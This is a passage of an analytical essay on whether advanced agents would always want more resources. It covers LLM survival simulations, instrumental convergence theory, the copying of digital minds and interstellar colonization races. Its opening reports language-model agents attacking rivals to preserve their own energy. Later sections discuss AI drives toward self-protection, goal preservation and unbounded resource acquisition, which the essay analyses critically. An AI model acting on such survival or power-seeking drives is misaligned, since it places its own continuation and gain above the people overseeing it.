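Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy instead. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o attacked in 16.7 per cent of trials.

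Masumori and Ikegami take this as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but it is too weak to support that conclusion. The percentages fit six trials per model, so GPT-4o's rate fell from five attacks in six to one in six, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. If the difference is real, it is evidence against a fixed instinct, because one sentence about a game did not change the agents' energy. The models learned from human writing, which contains many stories of starving people who turn on each other, and a prompt that mentions death and killing may simply have led them to write another.

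It is also unclear whether scarcity makes agents more violent. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed each turn. The agents made 11 or 12 trades when they needed little food, 29 when they needed a moderate amount and 8 when they needed the most. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate scarcity is best for cooperation, but the agents that needed the most food died early and had less time to trade. Attacks made up about 9 per cent of the agents' actions under the harshest conditions and about 12 per cent under the easiest. Most settings had only one run, so none of these differences is reliable.

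In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models spent energy on every token they produced, earned energy by answering exam questions, and shut down when they ran out. Models instructed to maximize the group's total energy sometimes gave so much to revive others that they shut down themselves. When given a way to sabotage rivals that took little energy, the models rarely used it, even when instructed to maximize their own energy.

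The most informative of these experiments lets agents change the rules. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a lake like GovSim's, and each needs seven units of fish a round to survive. They can propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them. A law might limit catches, tax and redistribute fish, or expel a member. Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every condition.

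When the lake could yield 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5 to 75 per cent. That gain may be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant after correction for Rehm's multiple comparisons. When the yield fell to 28, enough for only four agents, lawmaking hardly helped. Agents often proposed to expel someone, but only 1.6 per cent of proposals that named a specific agent passed across all the lakes.

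Two changes each raised the share of runs on the harshest lake that ended in survival without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, or 11 runs in 40. The first let the models reason at greater length, and they expelled members in all 11 successful runs. The second gave the community 100 units of savings at the start. Agents then almost stopped proposing expulsions, and in 10 of the 11 successful runs they kept all five members by redistributing the savings. The larger supply removed most of the conflict because each agent needed only seven units. If one of them had wanted as many fish as possible, the agents would have competed for the extra 100 units too.

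Rehm's agents were also very sensitive to wording. The share willing to vote for their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on a single sentence of framing. We can learn little from such results about what a model wants apart from its prompt, and it may not have stable wants.

The rules of a toy world also determine much of what can happen in it. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), half the agents mainly need sugar and half mainly need spice, so they must trade to live, though they can cheat. In Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test, the agents had nothing to trade for and nowhere to go. Agents in these worlds cannot build power stations, settle empty regions or sign contracts that a court will enforce, which are the options that would matter most in an expanding civilization.

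### How far this carries over to superintelligent agents

When human demand levels off, it is often because of the limits of the human body. A person can eat only so much, and is awake to use a lamp for only about sixteen hours a day. A machine that could copy itself or add to its memory would have no such limit, so the flattening of demand for food or fridges is poor evidence of how much it would use. The history of new products is more relevant, because superintelligent machines would presumably be very good at inventing uses for energy.

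Surveys of human wants matter most if people stay in control and machines do what their owners ask, because demand would then come from people, most of whom seem to have limited wants. This does not refute step 2, which requires only one agent with a use for more. In every country Bain and Bongiorno studied, at least 8 per cent of people said they wanted all they could get. Those people also tended to value power and success, so they may be more likely than others to end up owning the machines.

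The simulations use real AI systems, but they mostly measure skill at managing a resource. Agents that emptied a reserve they would need later were making a mistake, and a superintelligence should make fewer such mistakes. It could conserve resources and still want everything it could get, just as someone who wants to catch as many fish as possible over a lifetime has good reason to look after the lake. No experiment with today's models can show which goals a superintelligence would have.

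## Theory of goals and populations: whether some agent always wants more

Theorists can work out what an agent with a given goal would do with more energy and matter, even without knowing which goals a superintelligence would have. They can also ask whether goals matter much if agents keep multiplying, since enough agents could use up any fixed supply even if each wanted little.

### What a doubling is worth to different agents

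Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives a higher number to an outcome the agent likes more. Let R be the resources an agent controls, in units that are each just enough to keep one mind running. Three simple functions are

linear: u = R

logarithmic: u = ln R

saturating: u = 1 − e^(−R)

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has roughly linear utility, because each extra kilogram of metal makes as many paperclips as the last. Many people seem to have roughly logarithmic utility in money. A caretaker that wants only to keep one garden healthy has saturating utility, because it soon has all the water and light the garden needs. The table gives the utility each agent gains when its resources double.

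| Doubling | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 units | 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 10 to 20 units | 10 | 0.69 | 0.000045 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 units | 1,000 | 0.69 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| 1 million to 2 million units | 1 million | 0.69 | practically zero |

The columns have no common unit, so it helps to compare the risks each agent would take. Suppose an agent with 1,000 units can take a gamble that will either double its resources or leave it with one unit. The linear agent accepts if the chance of losing is below about 50 per cent, and the logarithmic agent if it is below 9 per cent. The saturating agent refuses unless the chance is smaller than 1 in 10⁴³³. The logarithmic agent becomes more cautious as it gets richer, and with a million units it accepts only if the chance of losing is below 5 per cent, but it never stops wanting to double what it has. Only the saturating agent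 would stop gathering resources, because more of them eventually become nearly worthless to it and gathering them always takes some effort.

The linear and logarithmic agents therefore have insatiable goals, and the caretaker has a satiable one. Bostrom calls values like the caretaker's "resource-satiable", meaning that limited resources can fulfil them almost completely.

*What kinds of grand futures are there?* compares good futures that people might aim for, which would take very different amounts of matter. In "modest futures", people live idyllic lives with meaningful relationships and don't spread far. People devoted to Earth's plants and animals might build enormous structures to protect them but never settle space. Those who wanted as much happiness as possible might race to turn all the matter they could reach into something that feels bliss. Those who valued deep thought might pull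 galaxies together to build bigger computers.

A small change in a goal can determine whether limited resources are enough to satisfy it. Making everyone now alive happy would take a limited amount of resources, but making as many happy people as possible would take all available resources. Human wants could also change. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that the value people place on wealth grows only logarithmically, or even more slowly, because of contingent facts about modern human psychology, so future decision-makers may not share this attitude.

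### The instrumental argument

An agent might gather energy even if its goal has nothing to do with energy. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. He called these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It would still try to get more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), because these help with almost any goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists extra hardware, backups and protection among the things an agent could make from these resources. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means.

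*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, others produce them, and the agent can use resources from one region in any other. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it picks the plan with the highest utility.

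Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, which might be where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it uses and yields something extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts something from the region. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

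The theorem shows only that the agent takes something, but a toy example in the same paper shows how it could take nearly everything. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. If the humans' region has 100 bits and the agent's region has 100 0s, the agent does best by burning all the humans' bits and using the energy to change all its 0s to 1s.

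Now suppose the agent's own region starts with 90 ones and only 10 zeros. After burning 10 of the humans' bits, the agent has everything it wants and would gain nothing by burning the other 90. The model therefore does not establish step 2, because it derives the agent's behavior from the assumption that the agent still has something to improve.

If an agent still has something to improve, abundant resources elsewhere give it no reason to leave any untouched. The physicist Frank Tipler had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would ignore humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent would strip the Earth as well as the asteroids unless taking the Earth's resources used up more than it gained. They doubt that taking them would use up that much, because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

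The paper also acknowledges that its model is crude. The agent finds the best plan without error, as if it knew everything, and it stands outside the universe it acts on. The model covers rivals only if the agent can predict what they will do.

### What the critics dispute

Something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much of his time and might not work. He also imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would only delay the milk.

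Gallow then asks what we could predict about a rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He represents its desires by numbers drawn at random, one for each way the world could turn out, including which actions the agent takes. For any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When the agent has more options or faces a series of decisions, he finds that it tends to leave less to chance, keep its current desires, and keep more choices open. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources.

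The bias towards keeping choices open comes closest to what Omohundro predicted. Suppose an agent sees one prize a day for ten days, knows in advance what they all are, and can take only one. It takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine. If its desires are random, the chance of that is 1 in 10. Having more energy often leaves more choices open, so an agent with this bias would sometimes gather it. But keeping choices open is different from gathering energy, and Gallow shows that such an agent could even choose to play Russian roulette if surviving each round gave it another decision to make.

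How much this weakens the instrumental argument depends on how well random desires model real ones. An agent with random desires is as likely to dislike building solar collectors as to like it, whatever it could do with the power. But engineers are more likely to train machines to produce results, such as cures or proofs, and more energy helps with many results. Gallow agrees that we can reasonably expect training for a task to make some desires more likely than others, but he sets the point aside because the argument he criticizes assumes that we can't predict a superintelligence's desires.

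Other critics dispute the use of instrumental convergence to predict that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to recent theorems about power-seeking, among which he includes the work of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the prediction needs a strong version of the thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. The argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and the paper finds accounts based on probability and on fit inadequate.

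These objections weaken the case for lasting scarcity much less than they weaken the prediction of disempowerment. That prediction requires that a superintelligent agent would probably seek enough power to overwhelm everyone else, whereas Step 2 requires only that more energy would help at least one agent. The critics don't refute the claim that an agent with an unfinished goal will gather more resources whenever they help it more than getting them sets it back. How many agents would be in that position depends on their goals and can't be derived from a theorem about rationality.

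### Why an agent with modest goals might still want more

A satiable agent may want reserves in case something goes wrong. Suppose the caretaker's garden needs one machine to tend it, and each machine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the others. With n machines, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10ⁿ. The second machine raises the chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent, but the tenth raises it by less than one part in a billion. A caretaker with any other use for its energy would soon stop building spares. One that cared only about the garden might keep building them, because each spare would still make success slightly more likely.

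Security can also be a positional good, if the caretaker is safe only when its defences match its neighbour's.

A goal with no end date can also be insatiable, even if it takes very little power. With an allowance of 200 watts each, about twice what a human body gives off on average, eight billion people would use only 1.6 trillion watts. But stars burn out, and anyone who wants those people's descendants to live for as long as possible has a use for every kilogram of fuel. One extra Earth's mass, fed to a black hole that released 5.7 per cent of it as energy, would support eight billion people for another 600 billion billion years. Someone who wanted the population to last only a million years could ignore that fuel.

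### Copying and the return to subsistence

The population argument does not depend on anyone having an insatiable goal. It usually concerns digital minds, including uploads, which are computer models of human brains detailed enough to think as the original people would. Raising a child takes about two decades, but a computer could copy a digital mind as fast as any other file of that size. Robin Hanson's work on uploads and Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explore what would happen if such minds multiplied and competed.

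As Assadi summarizes the economics, there may be a limit to the wealth anyone can extract from a fixed quantity of resources. Once a civilization reaches that limit, income per person has to stop growing. If the population keeps growing, income per person falls to subsistence, which for a digital mind is the cost of running it. Hanson suggests that today's wealth may be a brief period between the poverty that was normal before the industrial revolution and the poverty that will return when growth reaches its limits.

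The calculation is short. If the population doubles every d years and each mind starts with S times the subsistence level, the surplus is gone after

t = d × log₂ S

Wealth a million times subsistence lasts for only about 20 doublings of the population, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The last row of the table shows the case where today's eight billion people share the Sun's whole output and need 200 watts each.

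| Starting wealth per mind | Doublings until subsistence | Time if numbers grow by 1 per cent a year | Time if numbers double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times subsistence | 10 | 700 years | 10 years |
| 1 million times | 20 | 1,400 years | 20 years |
| 240 trillion times | 48 | 3,300 years | 48 years |

Better engineering helps surprisingly little. A mind that could run on a thousandth of the energy would allow only ten more doublings.

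Birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, so people with plenty do not automatically have more children. But if some families want more children than others, and their children tend to share that wish, large families should make up a growing part of the population. Digital minds would pass on such a wish almost perfectly, because a copy of a mind that likes making copies of itself would like making them too.

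But this kind of growth need not make everyone poor. Suppose 1,000 minds each own a million times what they need to live. One of them copies itself, and its copies do the same, splitting the property equally each time. After 20 doublings, about a million copies live at subsistence, while the other 999 minds are as rich as before. The copies make up about 99.9 per cent of all minds but own only 0.1 per cent of the resources. They would urgently need more energy, so energy would be scarce. Whether this affected the other 999 minds would depend on how secure their property was.

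### Selection in favour of agents that expand

If agents differ in how much they want to expand, those that want it most will tend to become more common. Suppose one mind in a million belongs to a lineage that grows by 1 per cent a year while the rest keep their numbers constant. That lineage would make up half the population after about 1,400 years, or after about 20 if it doubled every year. The effect could be especially strong at the edge of settlement, where the fastest lineages arrive first.

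Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for an outcome that competition brings about even though almost nobody would have chosen it, and gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also more malnourished and had more disease. Most people would probably not have chosen this way of life for humanity, but over thousands of years nearly everyone ended up living by it.

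Digital minds could change much faster than farming societies did. Competition for work might make them more focused and more afraid of failing. Assadi mentions an extreme case from Bostrom, in which they lose the ability to have conscious experiences because it doesn't help them compete. The demand for resources would then come from agents that got no enjoyment from using them.

The recent past gives some reason to doubt that selection is this powerful. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and restricting it probably makes them less competitive. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without obviously being the most competitive available. Assadi argues that this happens because technology now changes too quickly for selection to favour any one way of life for long. If technology eventually stopped improving,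 as it might in a civilization close to the limits of physics, selection would have enough time to take effect.

### What could stop the growth

The most direct remedy is to limit copying. People have sometimes limited their use of a shared resource without a government forcing them to. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to restrict the number of licences. They divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along by one spot each day, and watched one another for cheating. A civilization could similarly license new minds. But illegal copies could be harder to detect than a fishing boat, because the computer running them might be hidden in any asteroid. One group that escaped the rules could eventually outnumber everyone who kept them.

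Stable goals would help limit expansion if minds that didn't want to multiply could be sure that their copies and successors wouldn't either. Assadi thinks advanced AI could make this possible. Machines don't have to die and hand over to a new generation, error correction can preserve complicated values exactly, and engineers could restore a system that had drifted to an earlier version. It is less clear that agents would choose to keep their goals. Gallow finds that a rational agent is more likely than not to keep its desires in many simple decisions, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Stability would also help preserve any expansionist goal that an agent already has.

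A singleton, which Assadi discusses as world government, could enforce limits on copying everywhere. He notes in its favour that the largest political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers, and that a sudden burst of growth could let one country overtake all the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar jump could take a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world government that lasted a million years would still cover only a small part of the time ahead. It could also become a tyranny, with no outside rival to compare it with or to help end it.

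Assadi names two other things that could prevent an evolutionary future. Independent powers might coordinate well enough to stop one another from competing in harmful ways, or defence might become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors. Strong defences would protect the 999 rich minds in the earlier example, but the expanding lineage could still multiply within its own borders, so energy would still be scarce there.

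Assadi reasons that an evolutionary future is unavoidable if all three safeguards are missing, which gives a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

He offers no estimates of his own. If each of the three factors were 50 per cent, the bound would be 12.5 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, someone would have to be about 80 per cent confident of each safeguard in turn, or nearly certain of one. The bound leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, and it covers any future that competition decides, not only growth to subsistence. The formula is still useful for showing how confident someone must be to dismiss all these outcomes.

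### Some agents or all agents

The claim that some advanced agent could use more energy and matter is much easier to defend than the claim that all of them want more. One insatiable goal, or one lineage that keeps copying itself, is enough to make the first claim true. The second has little support. A machine that fetches milk doesn't want more, and neither does a caretaker with one garden and nobody to fear, even if it plans a million years ahead.

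In Gallow's model, an agent with random desires choosing among three actions has at least a 25 per cent chance of picking each one. Suppose one of the actions is gathering more resources. We couldn't predict that any particular agent would choose it, but if 20 agents drew their desires independently, the chance that none of them would is at most about 0.3 per cent. The minimum chance of picking each action falls quickly as the number of actions grows, and with 20 actions it is only about 1 in 500,000.

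The word "independently" matters because a billion copies of one satiable system share one set of desires, so they are no more likely to include an insatiable agent than a single copy is. The most likely way for step 2 to fail is therefore that one satiable decision-maker, or a group with similar values, gains control early, limits copying and prevents anyone with larger ambitions from getting started. Without that kind of control, energy would be a free good only if no insatiable agent ever appeared anywhere.

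If insatiable agents appear, agents with modest wants may still get everything they want, as A and B did in the 100-unit example, though they might have to defend their share.

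## Models of expansion: racing for unclaimed resources

An agent with modest wants may be able to defend what it already has, but the stars beyond the Sun are still unclaimed. If each star goes to whoever reaches it first, an agent that wants a large share has to hurry, and so does any agent that expects others to hurry. Models of this race differ on how much energy and matter the racers would use up.

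### Seeds, oases and the fastest strategy

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, pictures space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A seed, or self-replicating probe, lands at an oasis and builds a colony. The colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds, most of which die on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis that nobody has reached, so the first seed to land owns it. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies make their own decisions, and that they differ in what they want.

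Let R be the resources a colony has to spend on seeds when it launches them, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. At the frontier, where every oasis ahead is still empty, each colony founds on average

G = R/(C × A)

new colonies. Suppose a colony can afford 1,000 seeds and ten of them survive. G is then 10, which is more than the lineage needs to keep going. A rival lineage could leave earlier, when it could afford only 100 seeds, and still have one survivor. Its descendants would save time at every stop and pull steadily ahead. The only strategy that nobody can beat in this way has no slack left, so G is exactly 1.

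Even if no colonist wants to win the race, lineages that stop to build monuments or enjoy themselves fall behind, and after enough generations everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who didn't stop.

Frontier colonists would spend a great deal on tougher seeds. If seeds face a constant risk per light year, halving the risk reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then worth as much as a million seeds that are twice as tough, so a colony should be willing to spend up to a million times as much on each tough seed. Colonists would wait to leave an oasis until its growth began to slow, for much the same reason that investors at home would wait for interest rates to fall before paying for a probe.

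### How much the race would burn

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth, such as asteroids with good ores and plenty of sunlight. They leave most of the starlight and the bulk of the stars alone, because a colony that stayed to build a Dyson swarm would lose its place at the frontier. Colonists who fall behind rush to catch up instead of settling down. This leaves behind a huge, nearly empty region full of unused energy, and Hanson suggests that we could be living in one.

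The model doesn't specify what fraction of all resources the race would consume. The fraction could be tiny, although the title suggests enormous waste. If colonists used all the light from a star like the Sun for 1,000 years before moving on, they would use one ten-millionth of what it gives off in its lifetime. Slower settlers could use the rest later. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the speed of the first would cover about half as much volume in the same time.

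*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later book chapter by Hanson (2008), describes a less bleak aftermath. If departing colonies leave even a little equipment and a few colonists behind, those colonists can settle permanently and repopulate the empty oases nearby. Selection only weakly disfavors leaving them behind, because doing so takes so few resources from the frontier. The settlers could then keep their oases, since defending a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than sending an invasion across interstellar space.

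The same chapter explains when coordination could prevent the race. While the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, anyone who breaks the rules and leaves early can expect richer and better-equipped ships to catch up. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, ships that leave later can't catch up, so threats from home no longer deter colonists. An agreement to limit the race would have to take effect before enough fast colonists with different aims had left. Some cooperation might even help colonists win. A line of related colonies that kept outsiders away and never sent two seeds to the same oasis would waste less than its neighbours and slowly gain ground on them.

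Hanson gives "at least a 5 percent chance" that these assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. Other writers often make a stronger claim, treating the model as the default outcome of an uncontrolled race.

### The energy cost of speed

A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here mc² is the probe's rest energy, the energy it would release if all its mass turned into energy. The probe must also carry fuel to stop. Even an ideal rocket, which turns its fuel entirely into a beam of light, must have a total mass of √((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)) times its payload's mass when it starts braking. The table combines the two requirements.

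| Speed | Kinetic energy ÷ rest energy | Mass with ideal braking fuel ÷ payload | Launch energy ÷ rest energy of payload | Years to travel 1,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0.27 | 2,000 |
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1,111 |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 14 | 86 | 1,010 |
| 0.999c | 21 | 45 | 955 | 1,001 |

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a fission rocket of about 31 tonnes could stop a 30-gram payload travelling at half the speed of light. At 99% of the speed of light, the fission rocket would need more mass than Jupiter, while an antimatter rocket would need about 3 kilograms.

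Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 11 times as much energy and saves nine years over 1,000 light years. Launching even a 500-ton payload at 0.999c, with ideal braking, would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a ninth of a second. Nine extra years of light from a similar star would supply more than two billion times that much energy. If a rival would otherwise arrive during those nine years, the gain is the whole star. Arriving first is therefore worth the energy at any speed in the table, provided that somebody has a use for the light.

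Damage from gas and dust limits a probe's speed long before energy requirements do. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates that the thin gas between the stars would deliver about 150 kilowatts per square metre to a probe travelling at 0.94c. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, though a long, thin probe could go faster. Larger grains of dust would cause explosive impacts. Racers with mature technology would probably all reach nearly the same top speed, at which more energy would gain them almost nothing.

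Racers also need not leave as soon as they can. If a delay of d years raises a probe's speed from v₁ to v₂, waiting gets it to a target at distance L sooner whenever

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Increasing a spacecraft's speed from 0.99c to 0.999c saves about nine years on a trip of 1,000 light years and about nine million years on a trip of a billion light years. A later, faster launch arrives first if the delay is shorter than the time saved, so rivals have little reason to rush their launches to distant galaxies while their engines are still improving quickly.

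### Direct launches and the number of generations

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations. A wave that crossed the Milky Way in hops of 100 light years would go through about 1,000 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three would be enough to settle the whole reachable universe, because a probe that can coast to the nearest galaxy can coast to a distant one if it waits longer. Each probe would settle a first star in its target galaxy, then launch probes from there to nearly all the galaxy's other stars at once.

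"Eternity in Six Hours" calculates what it would take to launch probes with several kinds of braking rocket. It assumes that every probe carries a 30-gram replicator, and that the Dyson swarm and launchers together convert a sixth of the Sun's output into the probes' kinetic energy.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Launch time using the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
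| Fission | 0.5c | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

With 500-ton replicators, the launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years, still very short compared with the journey. If this is right, colonists have almost no time to evolve into pure expanders, and the race uses a negligible part of even one star's energy.

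The disagreement with Hanson is largely about whether probes can survive such long trips. His 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in one voyage, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes travel billions. On their dust model, the number of probes that must set out for one to arrive is

exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is now the probe's frontal area, and ρ is the number of dangerous dust grains in each unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies at 0.99c they get about 31, assuming that the probe folds up to a frontal area of one square centimetre.

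The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the number of dangerous grains and the probe's frontal area, so a small error in either can change it greatly. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, or the frontal area were ten square centimetres, the number would rise from 31 to more than 700 trillion. Ten hops of a tenth of the distance would then need only 31 probes each, and expansion by short hops would again involve the many generations that Hanson's model requires. Slowing down would also help, since fewer grains are dangerous at lower speeds, but a racer that slows down may lose to faster rivals. Nobody has measured the dust between galaxies well enough to determine how many probes a long hop would need.

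### A race between two groups with the same technology

Armstrong and Sandberg's model has no rivals, but Sandberg adds them. He supposes that a group turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, so the probes reach a Lorentz factor of γ = 1/f. Putting half the mass into probes gives a speed of 0.87c, while putting in a tenth gives 0.995c but only a fifth as many probes.

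If two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer group wins everything. It can send the same probes to the same targets as the poorer group and use its extra resources to make them faster. Concentrating on a few targets doesn't help the poorer group, because the richer one can copy that too. Secrecy gives the poorer group a chance, and so does the speed limit, because more energy no longer helps once both groups have reached it.

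A poorer group can also win if its rival plans badly. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light years away, arriving after 240 years at 0.83c. The other group could reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years if it went straight there too. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it must spend at least seven years but less than 40 gathering resources. The richer group could have prevented this by taking the nearby stars itself.

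Sandberg concludes that speed alone would waste very little. A solar system's mass, turned into probes and energy, could send more than 5,000 tonnes at 0.96c towards each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. He says waste could still be large if racers who had all reached the top speed launched vast numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of arriving first. It could also be large if groups lost contact before agreeing on rules, and then fought or used resources early that would have been worth far more later. His figure for this second loss, a factor of 10³⁰, comes from the aestivation argument that Bennett and colleagues dispute, so it is much too high if they are right.

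### Whether more probes would win more stars

The lottery tickets are central to a 2026 forum exchange that began as a discussion of AI. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a case in which humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI with different goals controls 1 per cent. If humans can copy any strategy the AI uses to gain influence, they might expect to end up with at least 99 per cent of the universe. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* that the argument requires a fixed total of resources, and that a race for the stars could consume part of that total.

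The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied, while noting that he hadn't looked into the question seriously, that a very small fraction of resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more resources would not help. Dai accepted that more speed might gain little but thought sending more colony ships and warships could still win more stars.

Dai illustrated this with a simple game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they burn amounts a and b of the first galaxy, the first player gets a share a/(a + b) of the second. That player ends up with

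0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

Burning slightly more is worthwhile as long as b/(a + b)² is greater than 1. When both players follow this rule, each does best to burn 0.25 of a galaxy. They then split the second galaxy equally, as they could have done without burning anything, and together waste half a galaxy out of two. If n players shared the first galaxy equally, the total waste would rise to (n − 1)/n of a galaxy, which is 90 per cent with ten players.

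The game assumes the point in dispute, because a player who burns twice as much as a rival always wins twice as large a share, however much both have already burned. That rule might hold if each extra probe had an independent chance of arriving first, but it would be false if one well-made probe per star were nearly certain to arrive and could then defend itself.

Time may also limit the waste. Another participant pointed out that settlers need time to turn matter into energy, and the frontier may be far away before they have burned much. Dai answered that small black holes might let them consume a star quickly, and that there could still be galaxies within range to fight over. Nobody in the exchange calculated how fast that could happen. On present evidence, a race seems more likely to waste a small fraction of the total than most of it. This conclusion is weak because no published model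 combines top speeds, spare probes and rapid burning of stars.

Dai also argues that a willingness to risk waste can be an advantage in itself. Suppose A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, while B values its own at 3 and A's at nothing. First A and then B may take a gamble that gives the gambler a 60 per cent chance of winning and carries a 40 per cent chance that both lose everything. If both decline, each has an even chance of winning. B would gamble, since 0.6 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 3. A therefore expects 1.8 from gambling, 1.2 from letting B gamble, and 2 from giving up. So A gives up, and B wins without wasting anything.

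### Settlers who value something besides expansion

Even a race that wasted little could end badly if agents that cared only about expanding ended up with everything. In Hanson's model, a lineage slows down if it spends resources on any other aim. But a probe could postpone its other aims until the race was over. It would need only an extra instruction to stop expanding at some point and use its resources for happy lives, research or anything else its makers valued. If that instruction added a billionth to the probe's data and slowed it by a trillionth, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

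In an endless universe, even that difference would eventually decide who got nearly everything. If dark energy is constant, the cosmic event horizon ends the race before that happens. Settlers with delayed aims would also waste less, since they would have no reason to burn anything more once no targets remained in reach. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so a large share of all stars would be among the last claimed.

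This reply to Hanson assumes that probes can copy their goals without error for billions of years, and that they will stop as planned even if everyone around them is still racing. Digital error correction makes the first assumption plausible. The second is harder to judge, since a settler far from home would have nobody to hold it to the plan.

### Other civilizations

The rivals discussed so far all come from Earth. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) models civilizations that start at random places and times and spread in all directions until they meet, like bubbles in boiling water. Some time after a civilization's probes pass through a region, settlers there begin using its matter for energy.

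Olson argues that even if nearly all civilizations stay at home, the few that expand will control almost all the resources. One possible cause of expansion is an AI with a crude goal, such as maximizing its performance, which would have no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy. Olson's probes collect gas and reproduce as they fly, so unlike Armstrong and Sandberg's, they could go through many generations. He still sees no fundamental obstacle to copying their instructions accurately. He considers cases in which civilizations turn 1 to 5 per cent of the universe's matter into radiation, but calls his estimates of how much they could convert and how fast "effectively pure guesses".

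The number of such civilizations determines how much each could hold. If they start at about the same time and expand at similar speeds, close to the speed of light, each ends up on average with the space around its starting point. Its share of the affectable universe is the volume of that space divided by the total volume, about 18,800 cubic billion light years.

| Typical distance between starting points | Average share of the affectable universe | Galaxies, out of 20 billion |
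|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion light years | 1 in 150,000 | 130,000 |
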